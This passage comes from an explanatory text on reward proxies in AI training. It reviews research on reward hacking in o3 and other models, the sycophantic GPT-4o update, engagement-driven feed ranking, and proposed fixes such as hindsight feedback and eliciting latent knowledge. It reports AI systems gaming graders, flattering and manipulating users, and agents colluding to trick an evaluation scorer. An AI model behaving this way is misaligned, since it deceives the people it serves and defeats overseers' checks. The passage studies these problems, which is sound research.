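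The trend in o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Later checkpoints might also have learned the documents better or reasoned for longer, which would give them more chances to recall them. Apollo Research examined these explanations and found that they did not adequately explain the change.

### Replications and the effect of varied training

vigji compared Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers and did not find the trend seen in o3. Olmo may not have become more reward-seeking, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs enough. Apollo Research had needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked reliably, and warned that this would make a negative result on a new model ambiguous.

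Models also differ in how broadly they learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, some of which the researchers kept out of training. After training on the other exploits, GPT-OSS models also used the unfamiliar ones more often. Qwen models did so only when the researchers explicitly asked them to cheat. Similar training may therefore teach one model a few exploits and another a general tendency to look for them. Kimi K2.5's small grader gap is consistent with this, since Redwood Research had the impression that the training affected it less than it affected gpt-oss-120b.

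Training conditions may explain some of the variation between experiments. A framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, published by Apollo Research in December 2026, could help measure their influence. Variety in training may matter, since the model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to show why. Its authors wanted to predict which behaviours would spread during reinforcement learning. They found that a behaviour's frequency beforehand was informative but could change dramatically, and that they could predict the outcome better by also considering how much reward the behaviour earned. In each batch of training, a behaviour gains strength in proportion to

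(share of attempts that show the behaviour) × (its average advantage in reward)

Suppose a habit appears in half of a model's attempts at one kind of task, with an average advantage of 0.4. If training includes only that task, the habit gains 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 units per batch. If training is spread evenly over ten kinds of task, the habit appears in only 5% of attempts and gains 0.02. Suppose the model also reasons about the grader in 10% of its attempts at every kind of task, with the same average advantage. This reasoning gains 0.04 in both cases, which is a fifth of the habit's gain in the narrow training and twice its gain in the varied training. The comparison assumes that reasoning about the grader is equally useful on every task, and that practice on one task strengthens it on the others.

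In CoinRun, varied training helped because a few levels with the coin in a new place separated the coin from the right-hand end of the level. It is harder to separate what developers want from what the grader rewards. Apollo Research points out that a model that correctly predicts its grader will earn high reward on any new training task, so adding tasks does not penalise it for seeking reward. Developers can add cases where the grader used to be wrong, but if they correct the grader first, a reward-seeking model can learn to satisfy the corrected version.

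The o3 checkpoints differ in how much training they had, so comparing them does not test the prediction about variety. If the prediction is right, copies of one model with equal amounts of training should show a larger grader gap when their training was more varied.

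## Observations of deployed systems

In laboratory experiments, language models trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate those users. A few months after researchers published that result, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on real users' approval, and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI had some reason to expect the signal to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

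OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Researchers call such excessive agreement and flattery *sycophancy*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In OpenAI's early assessment, the buttons were only part of the cause. The update also included changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 3 points higher than a flattering one, and two changes each add 2 points to the flattering reply's score. With either change alone, the frank reply still leads by 1 point, but with both, the flattering reply leads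 by 1.

OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model's behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial on ChatGPT, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between pairs of replies, and how much people use the model. The update had just made thumbs ratings a reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well on them. The network in the tank story passed its second test for the same reason. The only warning came from the expert testers, who did not rely on thumbs ratings.

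Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, and add a testing phase for volunteers. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025 it said that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

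Satisfaction months later is probably a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up, because by then users may know whether the advice worked. But it reflects only the harm they notice. If a chatbot persuades someone that a quarrel was entirely their friend's fault, they may lose the friend and still be satisfied with the advice.

OpenAI has also estimated how many users show signs of serious distress each week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports 0.07% for psychosis or mania, 0.15% for suicidal intent and 0.15% for potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at over 900 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people. The update also mentions parental controls and a planned feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

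These counts show where people may need help, but they are a poor measure of whether ChatGPT is good for its users. They could rise because the chatbot causes distress or because people already in distress turn to it. They also leave out anyone who shows none of these signs but would be better off using it less.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Nobody knows whether the updated GPT-4o valued approval or had only learned a flattering style. Twitter's ranking program is easier to interpret because its designers built it to pursue engagement. In April 2023, it predicted ten kinds of response to each tweet, including whether the user would reply, share it or spend at least two minutes on it.

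Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this proxy with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking program would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which is what Twitter would show without the ranking program.

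Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order. They said whether they wanted to see more like each one, what emotions the author expressed and how the tweet made them feel. The table shows the average difference between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Users' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| I want to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
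| The author is angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| The tweet makes me angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of −0.18 would mean that a random political tweet chosen by the ranking program scored higher than a random recent one about 45% of the time. The ranked political tweet would be the angrier one about 70% of the time, which is a much larger gap. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and left users feeling worse about the other political side.

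Twitter's own experiments found that the ranking program made people spend more time on the site. The program raised users' stated satisfaction very slightly overall but lowered it for political tweets. Anyone who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that engagement was working as a proxy for satisfaction.

Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by their measure of the target, picking the ten that each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. These feeds were happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

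The new feeds gave users more of what they asked for, but may have done little for their understanding of their opponents, so whether the feeds are an improvement depends on the target. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, and the ranking program had picked about half of them, so a feed with access to more civil tweets from the other side might do better. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

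404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Twitter's successor, X, still prioritized engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feeds should promote, and the resulting order of posts had no correlation with the engagement-based order. Engagement was therefore not a proxy for those values under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

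Asking about one post at a time may also miss part of what people want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged a feed as a whole, for example by its balance of perspectives. Someone could want to see each of ten angry tweets but not want a feed made up of them.

A site can change its proxy without becoming less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants weekly. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

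### Flattering advice and users' judgement

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may want to hear that they were right but may also need to know if they were wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much people liked a chatbot's advice and how the advice affected their judgement.

They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post they chose, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) dates these tests to between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

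Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the writer of one of four such posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The researchers assigned the replies and chatbots at random. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

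| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Endorsement made people like the advice more and made them less willing to repair the relationship. A company that trained a chatbot on these ratings would reward it for endorsing people who were in the wrong. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The letters show what people did with the advice, though nobody had to send one.

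Two null results matter for fixing the problem. A warm, human tone made no significant difference to how far people felt in the right or wanted to make amends, so making a chatbot sound more neutral would probably not help. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but endorsement affected their judgement just as much.

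The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. The researchers left it out because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned them whatever they said.

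It is also uncertain who was right in the real disputes. In the imagined ones, the Reddit verdict is a rough standard for who was right, so participants who became more confident that they were right were probably moving away from the truth. Participants in the third experiment were deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and gave only their own side. Some of them may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical chatbot misled them. All three experiments measured intentions within minutes of the advice, and nobody checked later whether people had reconciled.

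### Chatbot use and emotional wellbeing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes in detail a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied effects over a longer period. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and engaging voice) and one type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that causes harm).

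In their first analysis, in March 2025, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time. The regression coefficients were no larger than 0.04 for loneliness and 0.11 for dependence. A later version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

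Comparing people who talked for the same amount of time can be misleading, because the assigned condition affected how long they talked. Suppose lonely people talk for longer, and the engaging voice keeps everyone talking for an extra two minutes. Someone who talks to it for six minutes would have typed for only four. Comparing people at six minutes therefore means comparing typical voice users with unusually lonely text users, so the voice looks beneficial even if it has no effect on loneliness.

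Participants used the engaging voice for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. The engaging personality therefore increased use by 11% over the neutral one, without a detectable benefit to wellbeing. If a company treated time spent as a proxy for wellbeing, this would be a small divergence between the proxy and the target. However, daily use was so low that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

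The trial's most widely reported result is that people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and spent less time with others. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' scores at the start, but they did not assign anyone to heavier use. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. Researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random to find out whether heavy use causes harm.

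On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so they would have missed any effect that appeared in the first few days.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) combined the trial with data from ordinary users. They ran automatic classifiers on over 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as affection or requests for support, and received 4,076 survey replies. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature showed any given sign rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly in the most emotional tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

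An average over all users could therefore hide a large effect on a few. If a chatbot raised dependence by one point on the trial's five-point scale for 2% of people and did not affect anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.02 points. To detect such effects, companies need to look separately at the people most likely to experience them.

Longer studies may help show what causes what. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. The study found that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. If both are true, the heavy use linked to loneliness in the MIT trial could be partly a cause of that loneliness and partly an effect of it.

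### What companies disclose and what users can report

Outsiders know about the thumbs-up signal because OpenAI chose to describe it. Its account omits the signal's weight, how often the model flattered users before and after the update, and how strongly users in the trial preferred the new version. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate how much approval rose or how much worse the advice became.

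Restoring the old version of the model did not identify the cause, because it reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI could investigate by training several copies, leaving out a different change each time, and comparing how much they flatter users. Outside researchers do not have the data or the model to do this.

In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* examined an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents found a general way to cheat in an evaluation within four hours, then worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact their report. They said the redactions removed nothing important to their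 conclusions, except where noted.

Even with better access, the target would still be hard to measure. All these studies of users depend mainly on what people say about themselves, which a chatbot can influence. In the flattery experiments, participants described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one, so they didn't seem to notice that it was taking their side. A chatbot that convinces someone their life is going well could raise their score on a wellbeing questionnaire as much as one that improves their life. The household assistant does something similar when it asks for a smile.

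Twitter's ranking program had probably also already shaped the recent tweets that Milli and colleagues used as the standard for judging it, because it influences which accounts people follow and what others post to get attention. Their audit may therefore underestimate how much the program changes what people see.

A stronger study would combine the advantages of the existing ones. OpenAI's trial before the April release compared two versions of a real product, but it measured approval. Cheng and colleagues measured judgement, but only in a single sitting. A company could randomly assign volunteers to use one of two versions for several months, then ask their friends and families how the volunteers were doing. Friends and families can be wrong, but the chatbot would have had much less opportunity to influence their answers.

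## Trials of giving the evaluator better evidence

Asking friends and family is one way to get evidence that a chatbot has less control over. Researchers have tried to improve reward signals on the same principle. Some make the evaluator wait for results or compare several sources. Others have the agent question its stated reward, remember what came before, or ask people what they want. Each method changes the observations the reward signal is based on. This may make the target observable or only replace one proxy with a better one, and the agent may learn to influence the new evidence too.

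### Judging advice after seeing the result

A chatbot tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, and the shopper gives the chatbot a high rating. The shopper learns whether the claim was true only when the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary RLHF rewards the chatbot for raising the shopper's expectations. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated result before asking them to judge.

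They tested it on chatbots that advised people about products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needed a product with a certain feature and chose between three options. The chatbot could see a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer could not see the features. The measure of the target was:

- −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature
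- 0 if they bought nothing
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, if they bought a suitable one

If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

The large language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customers. In one version of the training, it compared the service at two shops straight after the conversations. In the other, it was first told whether the product it had bought met the customer's requirement. The table gives results for a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, trained as the chatbot.

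| Feedback in training | Average rating (−1 to 1) | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have done much better by buying nothing. Simulated results lowered the ratings and made the advice useful on average, though the score was only 0.18 out of a maximum of 1.

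Liang and colleagues then tested another pair of chatbots, based on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios with one of the chatbots, rated it, learned whether their purchase was suitable, and rated the chatbot again.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
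| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. OpenAI's user trial before the April 2025 update had the same weakness. The shoppers, however, were not spending their own money, and they chose from a few set questions with prepared answers.

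The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On one test of whether a model can recognise false answers, training on immediate feedback reduced accuracy from 57% to 50%, while training on simulated results left it almost unchanged at 58%.

The simulator has no access to the conversation, so the chatbot cannot earn reward by persuading it that a product is better than it is. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the chatbot's incentive to distort the simulation, even if the simulator is inaccurate. But the chatbot can still learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicted that a certain brand never breaks down, training would favour recommending that brand. The shopping task left little room for such mistakes because the outcome was mainly whether a product had a listed feature, which is much easier to predict than whether someone will be glad they changed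 careers. This may be why the smaller simulator did nearly as well as the larger one.

The results also don't show what would have happened otherwise. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained on simulated results said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. Learning that its racks were adjustable would not show the customer that they could have spent $180 less. Liang and colleagues also tried showing customers information about every option, which would expose the false claim, but real shoppers rarely get that information.

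A longer wait reveals more of the target. Suppose each step into the future counts for a fraction *g* as much as the step before, and the evaluator sees *N* steps past the conversation. Liang and colleagues prove that the evaluator can misjudge the difference between two ways of behaving by at most

*g*^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − *g*)

With *g* at 0.9 and *N* at 20, this is about 11% of the largest possible difference. With *g* at 0.99 it is 81%, so 20 steps could miss most of a harm that builds up slowly.

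In the shopping task, judging later makes the proxy nearly match the target for the product the customer bought. For advice with distant results, judging later mostly replaces the user's prediction with the simulator's. The user also remembers the conversation when rating later, so a chatbot could still earn a better rating by lowering expectations.

### Treating the stated reward as a clue

Waiting does not help if the rule that scores the results is wrong. In the lava example from *Inverse Reward Design*, the reward is wrong because the designer wrote it without considering lava. The paper has the robot treat the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and consider which environment the designer had in mind.

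The robot assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in that environment:

P(stated reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

Here *V* is the true reward that a robot following the stated reward would earn in the designer's environment, and *β* is how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Suppose one possible true reward ignores lava and another subtracts 10 for touching it. On a map without lava, the robot would earn the same under both. The stated reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as before.

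The robot must then plan cautiously. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth 5, 0 or −5, and a detour around the lava lowers the reward by 2. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through it to avoid losing 2. A robot that assumes the worst value for each square takes the detour.

The researchers tested this on grid maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. In the harder tests, the robot could not observe the terrain type directly. It received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and none of them was a label for lava. The designer valued the goal at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, then fitted a rule to 1,000 examples of these three terrains.

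The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the rule literally, and it did nearly as well as in a simpler test where one input identified lava directly. Both robots did worse when the designer first trained a program to classify every square as dirt, grass or goal. The program has no category for lava, so it will probably classify at least one lava square as the goal.

This method could help the household assistant. A reward for every smile and a reward for only unrequested smiles would have led to the same behaviour in the cases the company had in mind, helping the owner and ignoring them. An assistant that knew this would treat either reward as possibly the intended one, and if it were cautious, it would not ask for smiles. But it might also refuse to invite a friend the owner would love to see, if the company had not considered that case either. The researchers acknowledge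 that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

The robot learns where the stated reward is uninformative, but it never learns what lava is worth, so a gap remains between the stated and true rewards. Even this works only if the possible rewards it considers include one close to the true reward and it knows which situations the designer considered. The robot can do little to influence this evidence, since the designer wrote the reward beforehand. It would have more influence if it asked the designer follow-up questions, which the researchers suggest as a way to make it less timid.

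In another of their tests, two sensors gave the same reading for every square of the designer's map, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the goal. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the goal. A second source can therefore help an agent notice when the first has become unreliable.

### Comparing sources that observe the same thing

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward of each situation from the reward the agent observes there, and calls a situation *corrupt* when the two differ. In one example, a house robot discovers that its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

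If any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in every case. For each possible world, there is a mirror world in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption makes the observations identical. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, just as the robot cannot tell a rewarding shower from a broken sensor, so it must behave the same way in both. If it earns 90 points over 100 steps in one, it would earn 10 in the other.

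Treating the reward as evidence does not solve this problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that uses observed rewards only to infer true ones can still do almost as badly as possible, even if it knows that very few situations are corrupt. In their construction, the agent can lose 90% of the available reward with only ten situations, at most two of them corrupt. The agent's assumptions lead it to favour a particular observed reward, and the corrupt situation may be the one that produces it. De Font-Reaulx's argument that reward is evidence of something hidden therefore needs to include some way to check that evidence.

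Ordinary reinforcement learning provides no such check, because the agent learns a situation's reward only while in that situation. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and knows that the reward is corrupt in at most one of these rooms.

| What the robot can observe | Kitchen report | Shower report | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
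| Only the room it is in | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rooms from each room | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

In the first row, either reading could be false. In the second, the robot can also learn about the shower while in the kitchen, perhaps by asking someone there. The reports could then be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt, so the robot can trust them.

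If the kitchen report had put the shower at 0, the robot could infer that one report was false but not which one. With three reports and at most one corrupt source, the majority must be right. If two sources could be corrupt, the robot would need five reports. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each situation either from somewhere known to be safe or from more than 2*q* places, where *q* is the largest possible number of corrupt ones.

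Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to get such reports. Stories can describe almost any situation and are available in many places. A supervisor can evaluate situations while the agent is back in a laboratory where its sensors are known to work. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because it mostly reveals the value of situations close to the current one. They construct a case in which an agent misreads a person's actions in one place and so prefers to stay there forever. They also note that people learn values from several sources, including pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents' judgements.

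Checking everything can be slow. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random, and its limit on the average time needed is

4 × *D* × *A*^(2*D*) × *S*³

where *S* is the number of situations, *A* the number of actions, and *D* the average number of steps needed to get between the two situations that are furthest apart. With 10 situations, 4 actions and a distance of 5, this comes to about 21 billion steps. A more purposeful agent would probably need far fewer.

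A more serious limitation is the assumption that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is learning about. This assumption suits a broken sensor but not an owner who pretends to be happy. The owner's face, messages and remarks to friends could all give the same false impression, so checking all of them would be no better than checking one. Everitt and colleagues say that errors in people's own judgements probably need different assumptions.

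When its sources fail independently, the agent gets the target itself rather than a proxy. But the guarantee assumes that the corrupt places are fixed. An agent that can create new ones, for example by persuading the owner's friends that all is well, could exceed the limit of *q*. Adding sources would then only make the deception harder, unless the designers had another way to detect tampered measurements.

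Where no second source exists, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent limit how hard it optimises by choosing at random among all situations with a high observed reward, instead of always taking the highest. This loses at most about 6% of the available reward if at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt, good situations are common, and the agent can stay wherever it likes. A robot that knew of a thousand situations with a high observed reward would then rarely choose the shower, where its observed reward is corrupt.

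### Remembering how a smile came about

An agent's history can also serve as a second source of evidence. Zolnouri and Cayci argue that a reward model without memory can be *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the right answer, because it has to give the same score to a smile after help and a smile after a request.

Perfect labels do not solve this problem. Suppose a household assistant helps half the time and asks for a smile half the time, and someone labels every camera frame with the owner's true mood. The owner smiles in 74% of frames after help and 95% after a request, and is happy in 59% of smiling frames and 31% of the others. A reward model that receives only the frame will learn these last two averages. Helping then earns an average reward of 0.74 × 0.59 + 0.26 × 0.31 = 0.52, and asking earns 0.95 × 0.59 + 0.05 × 0.31 = 0.58, so the assistant will ask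 even though every label was correct. A reward model that also received the assistant's action would give helping 0.80 and asking 0.30, the true rates of happiness after each. If the assistant never asked for smiles, the frame alone would be enough to rank its actions.

Zolnouri and Cayci study a reward model that scores beliefs about the hidden state. Lang and colleagues' belief-aware RLHF models what the evaluator believes, whereas this method models the world. It has to learn that world model from data, so the beliefs will be somewhat wrong. The limit that Zolnouri and Cayci prove on the error in the learned reward has three parts:

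- a part that shrinks as people compare more pairs of episodes
- a part that depends on how wrong the beliefs are
- a part that comes from a correction the method uses to keep its estimates stable

More comparisons reduce only the first part. The other two grow roughly with the square root of the error in the beliefs, so cutting that error 100-fold would shrink them about tenfold. Past a certain point, a company would gain more from improving its world model than from paying for more comparisons.

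Errors in beliefs can accumulate over time, but Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the average error stays within 1/(1 − *α*) times the error that a single step can add, where

*α* = (1 − *a*)(4 − 3*b*)

and *α* must be below 1. Here *a* measures how quickly the hidden state forgets its past, and *b* how similar the observations from different hidden states are. Both lie between 0 and 1. In their four-state example, *a* is 0.71 and *b* is 0.32, so *α* is 0.88 and the error can grow to about 8.4 times its one-step size.

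If the hidden state never changes, *a* is 0 and *α* cannot be below 1. The guarantee may therefore cover a mood that changes by the hour but not a lasting preference. The method might still work for lasting preferences, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

With memory, the gap comes from the world model rather than the camera. If the model wrongly treats mood as the only cause of smiles, remembering the request will not help. The analysis also compares true and estimated beliefs on the same recorded history, so it does not cover what happens when an agent trained on the learned reward starts to act differently. Such an agent could seek out histories that the model misinterprets, so low error on past records would not show that the reward model is safe to optimise.

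### Asking before acting

An agent can sometimes get the missing information by asking for it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that learn one person's preferences over many tasks. A request such as "bring me my favourite drink" is ambiguous to an assistant that has not worked with the user before.

They prove that an assistant that never asks makes a number of errors proportional to the number of ambiguous tasks. Asking reduces these errors exponentially. If a fraction *γ* of *T* tasks is ambiguous, an assistant that guesses wrongly with probability *p* will make *γTp* errors without asking. If it then asks *k* questions per ambiguous task, each with *m* possible answers, it will make at most

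*γ* × *T* × *p* × *m*^(−*k*)

errors on those tasks. Suppose an assistant does 1,000 tasks, 20% are ambiguous, and it guesses wrongly half the time. With four possible answers to each question, the formula gives:

| Questions per ambiguous task | Total questions | Errors on ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | At most 25 |
| 2 | 400 | At most 6 |
| 3 | 600 | At most 2 |

The first 200 questions prevent at least 75 errors. Asking a third question per task takes another 200 questions and lowers the limit by only about five errors, which many users would not find worthwhile.

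The formula assumes that people answer truthfully and without mistakes, and that the assistant can always find a question that cuts its chance of error by a factor of *m*, whatever the answer. These are strong assumptions when the target is happiness. Someone who wrongly believes that a promotion will make them happy can answer every question honestly and still mislead the assistant.

Preferences also change, but an assistant that has recorded "likes cola" does not ask again, because the next request no longer looks ambiguous. Liang, Kruk and colleagues prove that in a simple case with two possible actions, a single change at a random point in 1,000 tasks causes at least 250 errors on average if the assistant is not corrected afterwards. If it is corrected after the first mistake, the change causes at most one error.

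The researchers tested four assistants with simulated users on household robot tasks and online shopping. The assistants could ask at most one question per task, which a language model answered. After learning each user's preferences, the assistants did new tasks without feedback. The researchers then changed the users' preferences, let the assistants learn again and repeated the test.

| Assistant | Robot tasks, original preferences | Robot tasks, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
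|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks first | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the robot tasks, the assistant that only asked questions did worse after the change than one with no memory, because it kept acting on outdated notes. Corrections helped more than questions in all four tests. Adding questions to corrections raised success by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points, but it prevented many mistakes while the assistants were still learning. Questions are therefore most valuable when a first mistake would be serious, such as giving someone food they are allergic to.

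A truthful answer can close the gap when people know what they want, as they usually do with drinks. For wellbeing, the answer is still a proxy, though a better-informed one. The assistant can also influence the answer, since it chooses when to ask and how to word the question. Someone who would have answered "tea" to an open question might agree to "coffee, as usual?", and the assistant would then record the wrong preference. These trials could not detect this effect because the wording could not change the simulated users' preferences. Researchers could look for it by having an assistant ask real users open or leading questions at random, then comparing its notes with what those users later choose for themselves.

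## Trials of reading the target from the agent's own world model

An assistant that asks questions can learn only what its owner can tell it. Sometimes the agent's world model contains a better answer. For example, the household assistant with a good world model treats a smile it asked for as weak evidence that its owner is happy, while an evaluator who sees only a photo may not. If engineers could read the assistant's estimate of its owner's happiness and use it as the reward, the assistant would gain nothing by asking for smiles.

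This can work only under three conditions:

- The agent represents the target itself, as well as the observations that usually go with it.
- Engineers can separate that representation from the agent's prediction of what the evaluator will see.
- Both of these remain true while training changes the agent.

Finding the right variable in an unfamiliar world model is part of the pointers problem, and is hard even when the target is as simple as a diamond.

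### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A predictor takes what the camera shows and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs a predicted video of what follows. The system carries out the actions whose video looks best to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might keep a thief out while another lets the thief swap the diamond for a fake, but both videos would show a diamond on its pedestal.

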